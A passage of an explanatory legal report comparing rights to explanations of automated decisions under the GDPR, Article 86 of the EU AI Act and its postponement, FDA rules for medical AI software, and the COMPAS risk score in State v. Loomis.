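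Unlike ECOA, this part of the GDPR holds software to a higher standard than people, since it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can't always avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on the result. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).

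### Article 86 and the postponement

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also applies when a person makes the final decision. Someone whom a decision significantly harms can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. Most medical software counts as high-risk under a different annex, so a patient usually couldn't use Article 86 to ask about a scan. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

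The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it took effect with most of the AI Act on 2 August 2026.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act probably gives a refused borrower nothing to enforce so far. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply yet, so a lender can argue that no credit model is legally high-risk. The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a system is already on the market when the postponed chapter takes effect, the act binds its operators only if someone significantly changes its design after that date. Every credit model in use today is already on the market. Read literally, the rule exempts today's lenders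 from Article 86 and would let a lender keep using an old model unchanged after 2027 without having to explain its decisions under that article. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A court could read the transitional rule more narrowly, because the legislators justified it mainly as a way of giving providers more time, and explaining a decision to one borrower doesn't require redesigning the system. The CJEU may not settle the point soon. In EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Bulgarian court asks whether Article 86 entitles a customer to know how a phone company automatically calculated his bills. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026), the engineer Adam Leon Smith thinks neither this case nor a second one can succeed on Article 86 yet. For now, a European refused credit by a program should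 rely on the GDPR.

### Medical software

American medical device law mainly requires evidence of performance and gives patients no right to the reasons for a model's prediction. Before a company can sell a high-risk device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Many moderate-risk devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a much lower standard of evidence than a trial such as MASAI.

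The FDA's 2021 guiding principles for AI devices, written with the Canadian and British regulators, call for test data independent of the training data, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and attention to how well people and the model perform together. Draft guidance from January 2025 also recommended reporting results for relevant groups of patients. Neither document is binding. They recommend much the same evidence a careful hospital would want, though the hospital still has to check whether the results hold on its own wards.

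Readability helps determine which software the FDA regulates. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some programs that make recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, a program must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the program. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however clearly its output is explained, so a program like Transpara needs FDA authorisation.

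Congress in effect let review by a clinician replace review by the FDA for programs that work from patients' records. This is reasonable for a program that adds up a NEWS total, because a nurse can check the sum against the chart, but it is harder to justify for a complicated model. The FDA's 2022 guidance, since revised, recommended a plain-language summary of the program's logic, data and validation results. A doctor could read such a summary of eCART and still be unable to tell whether a particular warning is right. The apartment-price experiments also suggest that the chance to review a recommendation is weak protection if nobody has tested whether users catch the errors.

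### Secret scores at sentencing

The best-known American case on secret risk scores, *State v. Loomis*, reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the owner of COMPAS kept its formula secret.

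The court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that his COMPAS score came from public records and his own answers, so he could check and dispute them. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include a score must warn that the formula is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders' risk too high.

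By checking the inputs, Loomis could have found an incorrect arrest record in his file, but he couldn't have shown that the formula gave too much weight to a correct one. The warnings don't help a judge much either, because a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it. A judge isn't allowed to use the score to set the length of a sentence, but reading it just before choosing one could easily influence the choice anyway. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

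The Constitution also requires little when a state refuses parole. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that even where state law creates a right to parole under certain conditions, the prisoner is owed only a chance to be heard and a statement of the reasons. Federal courts don't review whether those reasons were good.

CK thus has a stronger right to an explanation of a refused phone contract than Loomis had to an explanation of the score used at his sentencing. The two cases arose under different laws, and the GDPR doesn't govern criminal sentencing even in Europe. But the CJEU's way of handling trade secrets would work well in a criminal court. The owner of COMPAS could show the formula in confidence to the judge and an independent expert, who could then check whether the score had been calculated correctly and how much each fact about the defendant had added to it.
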